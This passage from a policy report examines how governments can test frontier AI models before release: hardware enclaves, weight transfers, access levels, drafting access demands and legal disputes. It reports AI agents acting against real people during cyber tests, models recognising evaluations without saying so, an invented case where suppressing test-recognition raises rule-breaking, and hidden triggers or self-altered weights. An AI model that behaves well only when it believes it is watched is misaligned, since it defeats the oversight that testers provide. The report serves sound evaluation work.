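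The software around the chip can fail as well. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of a system that uses enclaves to process private messages with AI. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have got around the system's privacy protections. The article explains how the problems were fixed, but a government would need a similar review before relying on a developer's enclave. NCC Group (2025), a security company, used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, and they did not examine the underlying confidential computing platform. A developer could reuse much of such a review for later tests if it kept the same system.

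Testers still depend on the developer's staff to load the model, make it run on unfamiliar software and fix it when it crashes. An enclave makes faults harder to diagnose because nobody can log in to inspect it. To check the set-up, testers can first run a few public tests inside the enclave and compare the scores with the developer's published ones.

Sealing the environment can also make a test less realistic. An AI agent that would normally search the web or download tools can't do so from an enclave with no outside connections, so testers would have to build a simulated internet inside it. For dangerous models the isolation is partly an advantage, since agents have already attacked real targets during tests. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help, because a model that altered its own weights or its test environment would no longer match the approved fingerprint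 and the machine would halt. But their procedure takes fingerprints as software loads, so the machine would have to keep checking to catch later changes.

A hardware enclave is therefore most worthwhile when the questions are secret and the test consists mainly of questions and answers. If the questions are not especially sensitive and testers need to experiment freely with the model's internals, a supervised room is usually better for now.

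### Who should choose the environment

Testers will tend to ask for more freedom than they need, and developers for more restrictions. The EU has dealt with a similar conflict over data from social media. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, approved researchers can get unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which has applied since 29 October 2025.

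A national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator, rather than the researcher or the platform, has the final say on how the researcher gets the data, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), a law firm's summary. The regulator must consider personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service, and it can require a "secure processing environment", either physical or virtual. It can also ask a data protection authority for advice, according to van de Kerkhof's *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (2025).

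These rules don't cover tests of AI models, but a law on testing could copy them. If the law named a secure environment as one way to provide access, a developer that offered a good one would have a clear argument that it had complied. The regulator could then choose the type of environment, such as a secure room or an enclave, to suit each test.

The coordinator's role is harder to copy because the coordinator stands between the researcher and the platform, while an agency that tests models requests access itself. A body with no part in the test, such as a national cybersecurity agency, should settle disputes over the environment. In the *Meta* case, the company had to go to court to get a virtual data room, which would take too long for a developer with a model to release.

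## When a copy of the weights has to move to the government

Handing the government a copy of the weights gives it control of the machines the model runs on. It doesn't let testers examine the model more closely, because they can also read and alter the model on the developer's machines. Whether a test requires government control of the machines depends on why officials want it.

### What control of the machines adds

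The best reason to transfer the weights is to keep the government's tests secret. Some test questions draw on knowledge that a government can't show a private company, such as which software flaws its spies use to break into foreign networks. The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers may not learn how their models scored. A hardware enclave at the developer's site can encrypt the questions, but the developer physically holds the chip that decrypts them. If the government runs the model on its own isolated network, the questions stay on that network.

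This argument supports only a limited transfer, because testers with secret questions often need just the answers. The government could run a sealed copy that accepts queries but lets nobody read the weights. A developer with security-cleared staff might also be able to host the test in its own cleared building.

Distrust of the developer is a weaker reason to move a copy. A company that wants to mislead testers can deliver the wrong file as easily as it can load the wrong model on its own servers, so the government would still have to compare its copy with the version customers use. Holding a copy does stop the developer from reading the tests or changing the model during testing. In the California case over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, a government lawyer argued that the company might manipulate future updates. Anthropic's lawyer answered that it can't alter Claude once the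 model is on government systems, and the government did not dispute this, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. But the copy would still contain any hidden trigger trained into the model before delivery.

A government might also want to study a model after its developer has withdrawn it. When OpenAI removes o3 from its API, for example, researchers who rely on the API will lose access to the model, but a laboratory with its own copy could keep using it. Continued access matters more for investigating an accident than for deciding whether to release a model. Even then, the government could require the developer to keep the weights and host the tests. A copy elsewhere is necessary only if the developer might go bankrupt, lose the file or refuse to cooperate.

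Finally, a government with its own copy doesn't have to wait for the developer's engineers or compete with customers for computing power. But for tests before release, a transfer may take more time than it saves. In January 2025 OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The weights arrived in May, and by late August the machine was running o3 on a classified network. A second model would probably take less time, but a government starting from nothing could hardly complete a transfer within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

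### Which governments have received weights

The delivery of o3's weights to Los Alamos is the clearest public case of a transfer. An OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory wanted the model for research, including work on how plutonium ages, rather than to test whether o3 was dangerous.

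Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to its chief executive in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). That doesn't establish who holds the weights, because a commercial cloud company helps run the military's version of Claude. Anthropic has also told a court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This is closer to a government test on machines the developer doesn't control, but the Pentagon is acting as a customer checking a product it intends to use.

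No government is publicly known to have received the weights of a closed frontier model to test it for danger. This is only weak evidence that none has, since the United States keeps much of its testing secret. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, but did not name the companies in the voluntary programme. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Neither report shows that the agency holds any weights, because "access" could mean an API account. The August framework, which is unpublished, might settle the question.

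### What it takes to run the copy

A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a portable drive, but a computer running a model of that size has to hold them in fast memory close to its processors. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips in Venado. Nvidia makes these chips with at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, which would give Venado about 246 terabytes.

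| Task with a trillion-weight model | Memory | Chips | Share of Venado |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 11 | 0.4% |
| Hold the weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 21 | 0.8% |
| Run 70 long cyberattack attempts at once | 3.8 terabytes | 40 | 1.6% |
| Fine-tune every weight | 16 terabytes | 167 | 6.5% |

The third row includes the intermediate results that the software stores for each token the model has read. At an assumed 0.4 megabytes per token and 100,000 tokens per attempt, 70 attempts need 2.8 terabytes on top of the weights. The last row is based on a common training method that stores about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight, its gradient and a running record of past adjustments. Training a small add-on would take far less. These figures are minimums, and testers would need more chips to get answers quickly.

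A laboratory with a machine like Venado therefore has plenty of memory, but computing time is scarcer. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for o3 was overwhelming from the start. Moving Venado to the secure network also cut off other research projects. A long series of safety tests would compete with weapons research for the same chips.

The government also needs serving software to run the model, which splits it across many chips and handles many conversations at once. Developers tune this software to their own hardware. Google designs its own AI chips, for example, so a laboratory with Nvidia chips would need a version of Gemini that runs on those. The developer may also have to hand over its serving software, which is another trade secret. A government could write its own, but mistakes might make the model look weaker than it is.

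Skilled staff may be the hardest thing to find. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and people to attack top models in tests. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations suggest that this claim is too strong, although testing a model that someone else runs takes less expertise than running one. Even the NSA was still learning how to run them in 2026, when its joint task force with US Cyber Command set out to assess how to use commercial models safely on the most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*. The European Commission's evaluation unit is small and would probably have to hire a contractor, which would give one more organisation access to the weights.

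### What a transfer adds to the intrusion

Giving a government a copy of the weights adds some risk of theft, however well the government guards it, because the developer still has its own copy. In a made-up example, thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 1% chance of stealing them from a well-guarded government laboratory. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6%. If ten governments each held a copy and guarded it equally well, the chance would be about 14%.

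Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta lost control of its LLaMA model in 2023. The company gave the model to approved researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak shows that vetting recipients is not enough if they can copy the file, although a release to academics is a poor guide to security at a nuclear laboratory. Hurel and colleagues also cite research in which RAND, an American think tank, documents dozens of ways to attack model weights.

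Insider theft is also a danger. Hurel and colleagues cite the 2025 US indictment of a former Google employee accused of stealing details of the hardware and software in the company's AI data centres. A government that received a developer's serving software would hold similar information.

Putting a copy of the weights on a classified network would not protect the copy the company keeps, even if, as officials can argue, the network is safer than the company's servers. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the AI companies' unpublished work on breaking encryption. That is a good reason to improve security at the companies.

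The developer also loses control over how the government uses the model and, as in the Pentagon dispute, may be unable to detect or stop misuse. An Anthropic executive, Ramasamy, told the court that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch" for military versions of Claude. Anthropic can update them only if the government and the cloud provider approve, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). These limits suit an army that doesn't want a supplier to interfere with its operations, but not a developer that handed over a model only for testing.

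Researchers at Los Alamos first used o3 for a wide range of science, and within about three months the laboratory had moved it to a network for weapons research. This doesn't appear to have broken any promise, since the partnership covered nuclear security from the start. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI had also said that its security-cleared researchers would review how the laboratories used its models in nuclear security work. A developer that hands over a model for testing could ask for the same right, because a cleared reviewer is one of the few outside checks that can work on a secret network.

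Deletion is hard to check. A witness can watch a technician destroy a drive, and an auditor can search the backups, but an earlier copy leaves no mark on the original. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require testers to destroy data and that set an end date for access. These terms give the developer a claim over a breach but don't help it detect one.

### Arrangements short of a full transfer

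The government could control a locked-down part of a commercial cloud. The military's use of Claude already resembles this: a cloud company runs the machines, and the developer can't log in. Testers would be able to keep their work secret and use a version of the model that doesn't change without their approval, and the cloud company could prevent them from downloading the weights. But the cloud company may not be neutral. Amazon, which provides the cloud for the military's Claude, is a large investor in Anthropic.

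The developer can also give the government an encrypted copy of the weights and split the key with it, so that neither half works alone. Both sides send their halves to a hardware enclave on the government's machine, but only after attestation shows that the enclave is running the agreed software. When the test ends, the developer destroys its half, which makes every remaining copy of the encrypted file useless.

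That would largely solve the deletion problem, as long as neither the whole key nor the decrypted weights left the enclave. But flaws in the chip could expose the developer's weights, and an intelligence agency with the machine in its own building would be well placed to exploit them. The developer could also block a test by withholding its half of the key. To prevent this, the parties could split the key into three parts, any two of which would work, and give the third to an outsider. The government and the outsider could then decrypt the weights without the developer's consent.

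A time-limited copy needs similar hardware, because an ordinary file still works after the contract ends. The enclave could require a new permission from the developer each week and shut down without one. On an isolated network, someone would have to carry the permission in by hand. A time-limited copy would suit a test with a fixed end date, but not research on a model that the developer has withdrawn.

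A neutral custodian would be more useful for that research. Businesses already use software escrow, in which a third party keeps a supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. A custodian could keep an encrypted copy of a withdrawn model offline, without needing the machines to run it. Running live tests would be much harder, because few organisations independent of both governments and AI companies have the necessary hardware and staff.

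### When both sides could accept a transfer

S. 2938 would make developers deliver weights to the Department of Energy on request, while the software lobby BSA wanted to remove weights from the EU's list. The two sides could reach a narrower agreement if supporters of transfer mainly want to learn what a model can do and critics mainly fear theft and misuse.

Supporters of transfers would lose little if the weights moved only for a specific test of a severe danger, and only when that test couldn't run on the developer's machines or in a cleared building. Critics would have much less to object to if the copy were sealed, kept on an isolated machine that already protected comparable secrets, and made unreadable when the test ended. Both sides would also need whoever held the copy to have binding security and legal duties. A classified test of whether a model can design a new weapon could meet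 these conditions, unlike a test that uses published questions.

Both sides might also accept a transfer if the developer had interfered with an earlier test, for example by reading questions it had promised not to read, but they would probably disagree about how to prove it. Critics would want evidence from someone other than the agency that wants the weights, and supporters would answer that requiring this rewards companies that hide their interference well. A reasonable compromise is to act on a documented discrepancy, such as the tested version of the model answering differently from the public one without a good explanation, and to send the copy to an independent custodian first.

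Avoiding the developer's schedule would not justify a transfer on these terms, because the developer can reserve machines and engineers for the testers. Keeping old models for general research would not justify one either, because a custodian can store the encrypted weights until someone has a specific question that requires running them.

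## Writing the demand and settling disputes over it

Once a regulator has decided how much access it needs, it has to write a demand that the developer's engineers can carry out and a court can review. If it demands "all technical materials", for example, the engineers won't know what to prepare, and a court won't be able to judge from the wording whether the materials are necessary.

### The eleven parts of a demand

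The parts of the demand work best in the order below, because the regulator can't choose the right version of the model or the right depth of access until it has decided what question the test should answer. The wording in the table is invented.

| Part | Weak wording | How the fault shows | Better wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | "Under our powers in the AI Act" | Nobody can tell which conditions the regulator had to meet first | "Under Article 92(1)(b), to investigate systemic risk" |
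| Question | "Assess whether the model is safe" | No result would end the test | "Can the model take over a defended company network without human help?" |
| Model version | "Your latest model" | The developer updates the model partway through | "The snapshot with this fingerprint, with the tools customers will get" |
| Depth | "All technical materials" | The developer hands over items that no planned test uses | "Queries, unedited reasoning text and output probabilities" |
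| Custody | "Provide the weights" | The regulator expects a delivery, and the developer prepares a room | "The weights stay on the developer's machines" |
| Safeguards | "Without safeguards" | The developer switches off the filters, but the model still refuses | "Filters off, and fewer than 1 refusal in 500 agreed requests" |
| People admitted | "Authorised officials" | An agency that wants to use the model joins the test | "Four named testers, none from an agency that carries out cyberattacks" |
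| Time | "By 30 June" | The developer's preparations use up the testing time | "Twenty working days, starting when the access works" |
| Permitted uses | "For official purposes" | An agency could use the model in an operation without breaking the terms | "Only to answer the question above" |
| Deletion | "Delete the model afterwards" | Transcripts containing working attacks remain | "Delete altered models, transcripts and recordings by 31 July, except one sealed copy kept as evidence" |
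| Reporting of limits | "Report the results" | The report gives a score without the test conditions | "State what the testers could not test, and why" |

The question is usually the hardest part of the demand to write. OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" cyber level is a useful template. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The definition specifies the target, the outcome and how much help the model may have. A regulator that borrowed it would still need to specify how many systems count as "many" and what counts as hardened.

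An official can check the depth of access demanded by crossing out one item at a time and asking which planned test would become impossible. If all the planned tests would still be possible without an item, it doesn't belong in the demand.

The terms on permitted uses should include rules for the testers' conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them before resuming most of its testing. A developer that has to share a dangerous model can reasonably expect any regulator to take the same precautions.

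AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of how to report a test's limits, because its abstract includes the warning that the safeguards were off. A report should also describe any restrictions the developer placed on the testers' access, as the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to do.

### Choosing the level of access

| Level | What it can establish | What it exposes | When to move up |
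| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | That a model can do something dangerous, and how often it fails under test conditions | The model's answers, and logins to any safeguard-free version | A failure or a clean result has several explanations that more queries can't separate |
| Grey-box | Why an attempt failed, how likely a rare answer is, and whether suspicions the model writes down affect its behaviour | Clues to the design, and reasoning text that rivals could train on | The model may be hiding an ability, or may suspect a test without writing so |
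| Fine-tuning | What a thief or downloader could train the model to do, and some hidden abilities | Training methods, and a more dangerous altered model | The question is why the unaltered model behaves as it does |
| White-box, on the developer's machines | Whether good behaviour survives when testers suppress the model's recognition of tests | Details of the design, and ways to weaken safeguards | The test involves secrets that can't enter the developer's machines |
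| Full weight transfer | Nothing more about the model than the same depth of access elsewhere, but the tests stay secret | A complete copy that someone could steal or reuse | – |

Testers can skip levels in the table. They can start with fine-tuning if the developer is about to publish the weights, or go from grey-box to white-box access without fine-tuning if they are investigating hidden motives.

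### An invented case

In this invented case, a developer plans to release a closed model in six weeks, in a country where the law lets a regulator test models before release. The regulator wants to find out whether the model can take over a defended company network without human help, and whether it behaves well in tests only because it picks up signs that it is being tested.

For the first question, the regulator builds a simulated network with no planted way in and connects the model to it through an API, with the safeguards off. To rule out a success rate above 10%, the regulator needs about 30 attempts with no successes, under the 3/n rule. The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. Even if all ten had failed, the test would have ruled out only success rates above about 26%.

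Each attempt also needs a time and spending limit. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in at Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but its median run took 15.4 hours. A limit near the median would have counted many of those successes as failures. The regulator therefore allows 72 hours and $500 per attempt, so the whole test costs at most $15,000 and takes at most nine days with ten attempts running at once. The regulator decides in advance to stop after any batch of ten with two confirmed successes, since further attempts would not change the answer.

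In the first batch, the model takes over the network three times. The testers read the records and find no unintended shortcuts, so the answer to the first question is yes. They note in their report that nobody was defending the network and that an ordinary customer would face safeguards.

For the second question, the testers use the version the developer plans to release, because removing its refusals could change the behaviour they want to observe. They give it 400 office tasks through the API that it could finish faster by breaking a rule, for instance by using a colleague's password, and it breaks no rules.

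A clean result like this is useful. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed instances. But in 90 of the regulator's 400 tasks, the model writes that it might be in a test. When the testers delete those remarks from its reasoning and let it continue, it still breaks no rules.

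The model may be well behaved, or it may still suspect a test without writing that down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in real tests by the UK's institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The invented developer also found unspoken awareness in its previous model, according to its own safety report. The regulator therefore records one unanswered question: whether the model would still follow the rules if it did not recognise the tasks as tests.

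The regulator can't answer the second question with more queries of the same kind, so it demands white-box access for that question only. The testers work in a supervised room at the developer's offices, on a separate copy of the model. They can read and steer its internal activity but can't take the weights away. They repeat the 400 tasks twice, once while suppressing the patterns linked to recognising a test and once while suppressing a meaningless pattern as a control.

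The model breaks a rule in 1 task under the control and in 22 of 400 (5.5%) when the testers use steering to suppress its recognition of tests. The regulator had decided beforehand that a rate above 2% would matter, so it concludes that it can't rely on the clean API result and asks the developer to monitor the model's actions after release. The 5.5% doesn't predict how often customers will see bad behaviour, because the steering may also have made the model less cautious in general.

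The regulator does not need a copy of the weights, because its test network contains no secrets and the testers did all their white-box work on the developer's machines.

Now suppose the simulated network reproduces a military supplier's systems, including a flaw that only the country's intelligence service knows about. If the model found the flaw during an API test, the developer could learn about it from the transcript. The developer has no security-cleared staff or building, and the intelligence service won't trust an enclave on a machine the developer physically holds. The regulator can then justify a transfer, but only for the first question, which requires a sealed, query-only copy on an isolated government network. The white-box tests involve no secrets, so they stay in the developer's supervised room.

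Getting o3 running at Los Alamos took months, so the transfer would probably take more than six weeks. A government that expects to run secret tests would need the machines, software and agreement with the developer ready before a model is finished.

### Whether the timetable is realistic

Without a transfer, the invented case takes 20 working days: three to set up access, seven for the API tests, eight for the white-box tests and two for the report. The developer has to prepare the supervised room during the API tests. The EU's Code of Practice also lists 20 working days as the minimum appropriate for most tests, but outside testers have usually had less.

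Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Its author, miclchen, compiled them with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of them against the original sources. The figures include only cases where someone disclosed how long the testers had. The Mythos 5.1 entry comes from Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra entry comes from Constantin.

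| Model | Outside tester | Time before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK's institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK's institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK's institute | None, reportedly |
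| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | UK's institute | 4 days on Zero Energy |

By this record, the API stage is realistic, since METR has had two or three weeks for similar work. The full 20 days would be unusual, and the closest precedent is GPT-5, which METR first received four weeks before release. A regulator that depends on the developer's goodwill should not plan on getting that long.

With only a week, the regulator in the invented case could still answer its first question, because one batch of attacks takes three days, but it would probably have to report the second as unanswered. Similarly, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time, according to miclchen. Anthropic, which could steer the model, suppressed one pattern linked to recognising tests and saw a moderate increase in misbehaviour,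 according to a passage that Ivanov quotes from the system card. Ivanov guesses that Apollo did not have white-box access.

Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since output probabilities reduce the number of queries testers need. But Charnock and colleagues note that testers usually need more time to use each additional kind of access, so a regulator with five days shouldn't spend them learning an unfamiliar interface.

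### Objections and extensions in the EU

A developer that receives a demand from the European Commission will usually do best to answer it item by item and offer an alternative for each item it disputes. If it needs more time, it must request an extension, with reasons, before the deadline. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission then considers whether the developer has substantiated the request and whether an extension could harm the investigation. The developer is more likely to get the extension if it opens an API account at once and gives a date for the rest.

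Developers can also object to the Commission's choice of an outside expert. The standard for proving that an expert fails the Act's criteria is high, but two other grounds for ending an appointment look easier to meet. The Commission may end it if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to keep adequate measures to protect confidential information. A developer with evidence of a new contract or poor security therefore probably has a better chance on those grounds. The regulation does not pause the test while the Commission considers an objection.

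The developer also has to argue without seeing the Commission's evidence, because the right to see the file begins only when the Commission sends preliminary findings before a possible fine. Until then, the developer may have only the reasons given in the demand to respond to.

### Going to court

In the EU, a developer can ask the General Court to annul a decision that requires access. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives it two months from notification to do so, and the court's rules add ten days. The developer can argue, for example, that the Commission had no power over an unreleased model, gave inadequate reasons or demanded more than it needed.

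Filing the case doesn't suspend the demand, so the developer still has to comply by the deadline or risk a fine. To get a suspension, the developer must show that its case is arguable, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that the balance of interests favours suspension. The court's president can issue a temporary order within days, before the Commission has replied.

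A developer can argue irreparable harm most easily when it would have to transfer its weights, because a later judgment can't ensure that every copy is deleted. The argument is much harder to make about an API account that the developer can close. As *Meta* suggests, the developer may have more success asking for conditions, such as keeping the weights on its own machines.

In the United States, a developer can decline to sign a proposed testing agreement. If Congress gave the government power to order access, a developer could ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it would have to show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can first issue a temporary restraining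 order.

A claim based only on the Takings Clause would probably not stop a transfer of the weights. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a company can't get an injunction against a lawful taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that wants to block the transfer would do better to argue that the agency has exceeded its authority under the statute, or to rely on another constitutional right.

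### Using a neutral technical expert

Many disputes will depend on facts that a judge can't easily assess, such as whether a remote interface can run a particular probe or whether the test version matches the one on sale. EU courts can commission an expert opinion, and US judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but only once the parties are in court. The experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model can't serve as neutral experts before then, because they work on the Commission's behalf.

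The regulator and the developer could instead agree on an expert before testing starts and give that person three working days to answer any technical question. In the invented case, the developer might claim that the regulator could do everything through the remote interface that it could do in the supervised room. The expert would try the planned steering experiment through the interface and report whether it worked. The court would still decide whether the law entitles the regulator to run the experiment.

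A neutral expert may be hard to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has the skills, but it reviewed the design of Zero Energy and helped the AI Security Institute improve its security. A developer in a dispute with the institute might reasonably want someone else, such as a university researcher with no recent contract with either side.

### What happens to the release

In the EU, neither a demand for access nor a court case automatically stops a release. To keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, the Commission has to order interim measures, which require a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. A refusal to provide access might count as the breach, but the Commission would need other evidence of the risk, such as a successful attack in an API test.

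In the United States, a developer can legally release a model while it argues with CAISI about access, although the export controls on Anthropic's models may make it reluctant to do so. S. 2938 would ban release until the developer had complied.

A developer that can release its model during a dispute gains from prolonging the dispute, while a regulator that can block the release in the meantime has little reason to hurry. It would be fairer for the developer to hold the release for ten working days while the expert answers the technical questions and the testers run the undisputed tests. The developer could then release a closed model unless the tests had found a serious danger, because it could still withdraw the model later. The release of an open-weight model should wait until the disputed tests are finished or a court has rejected them.
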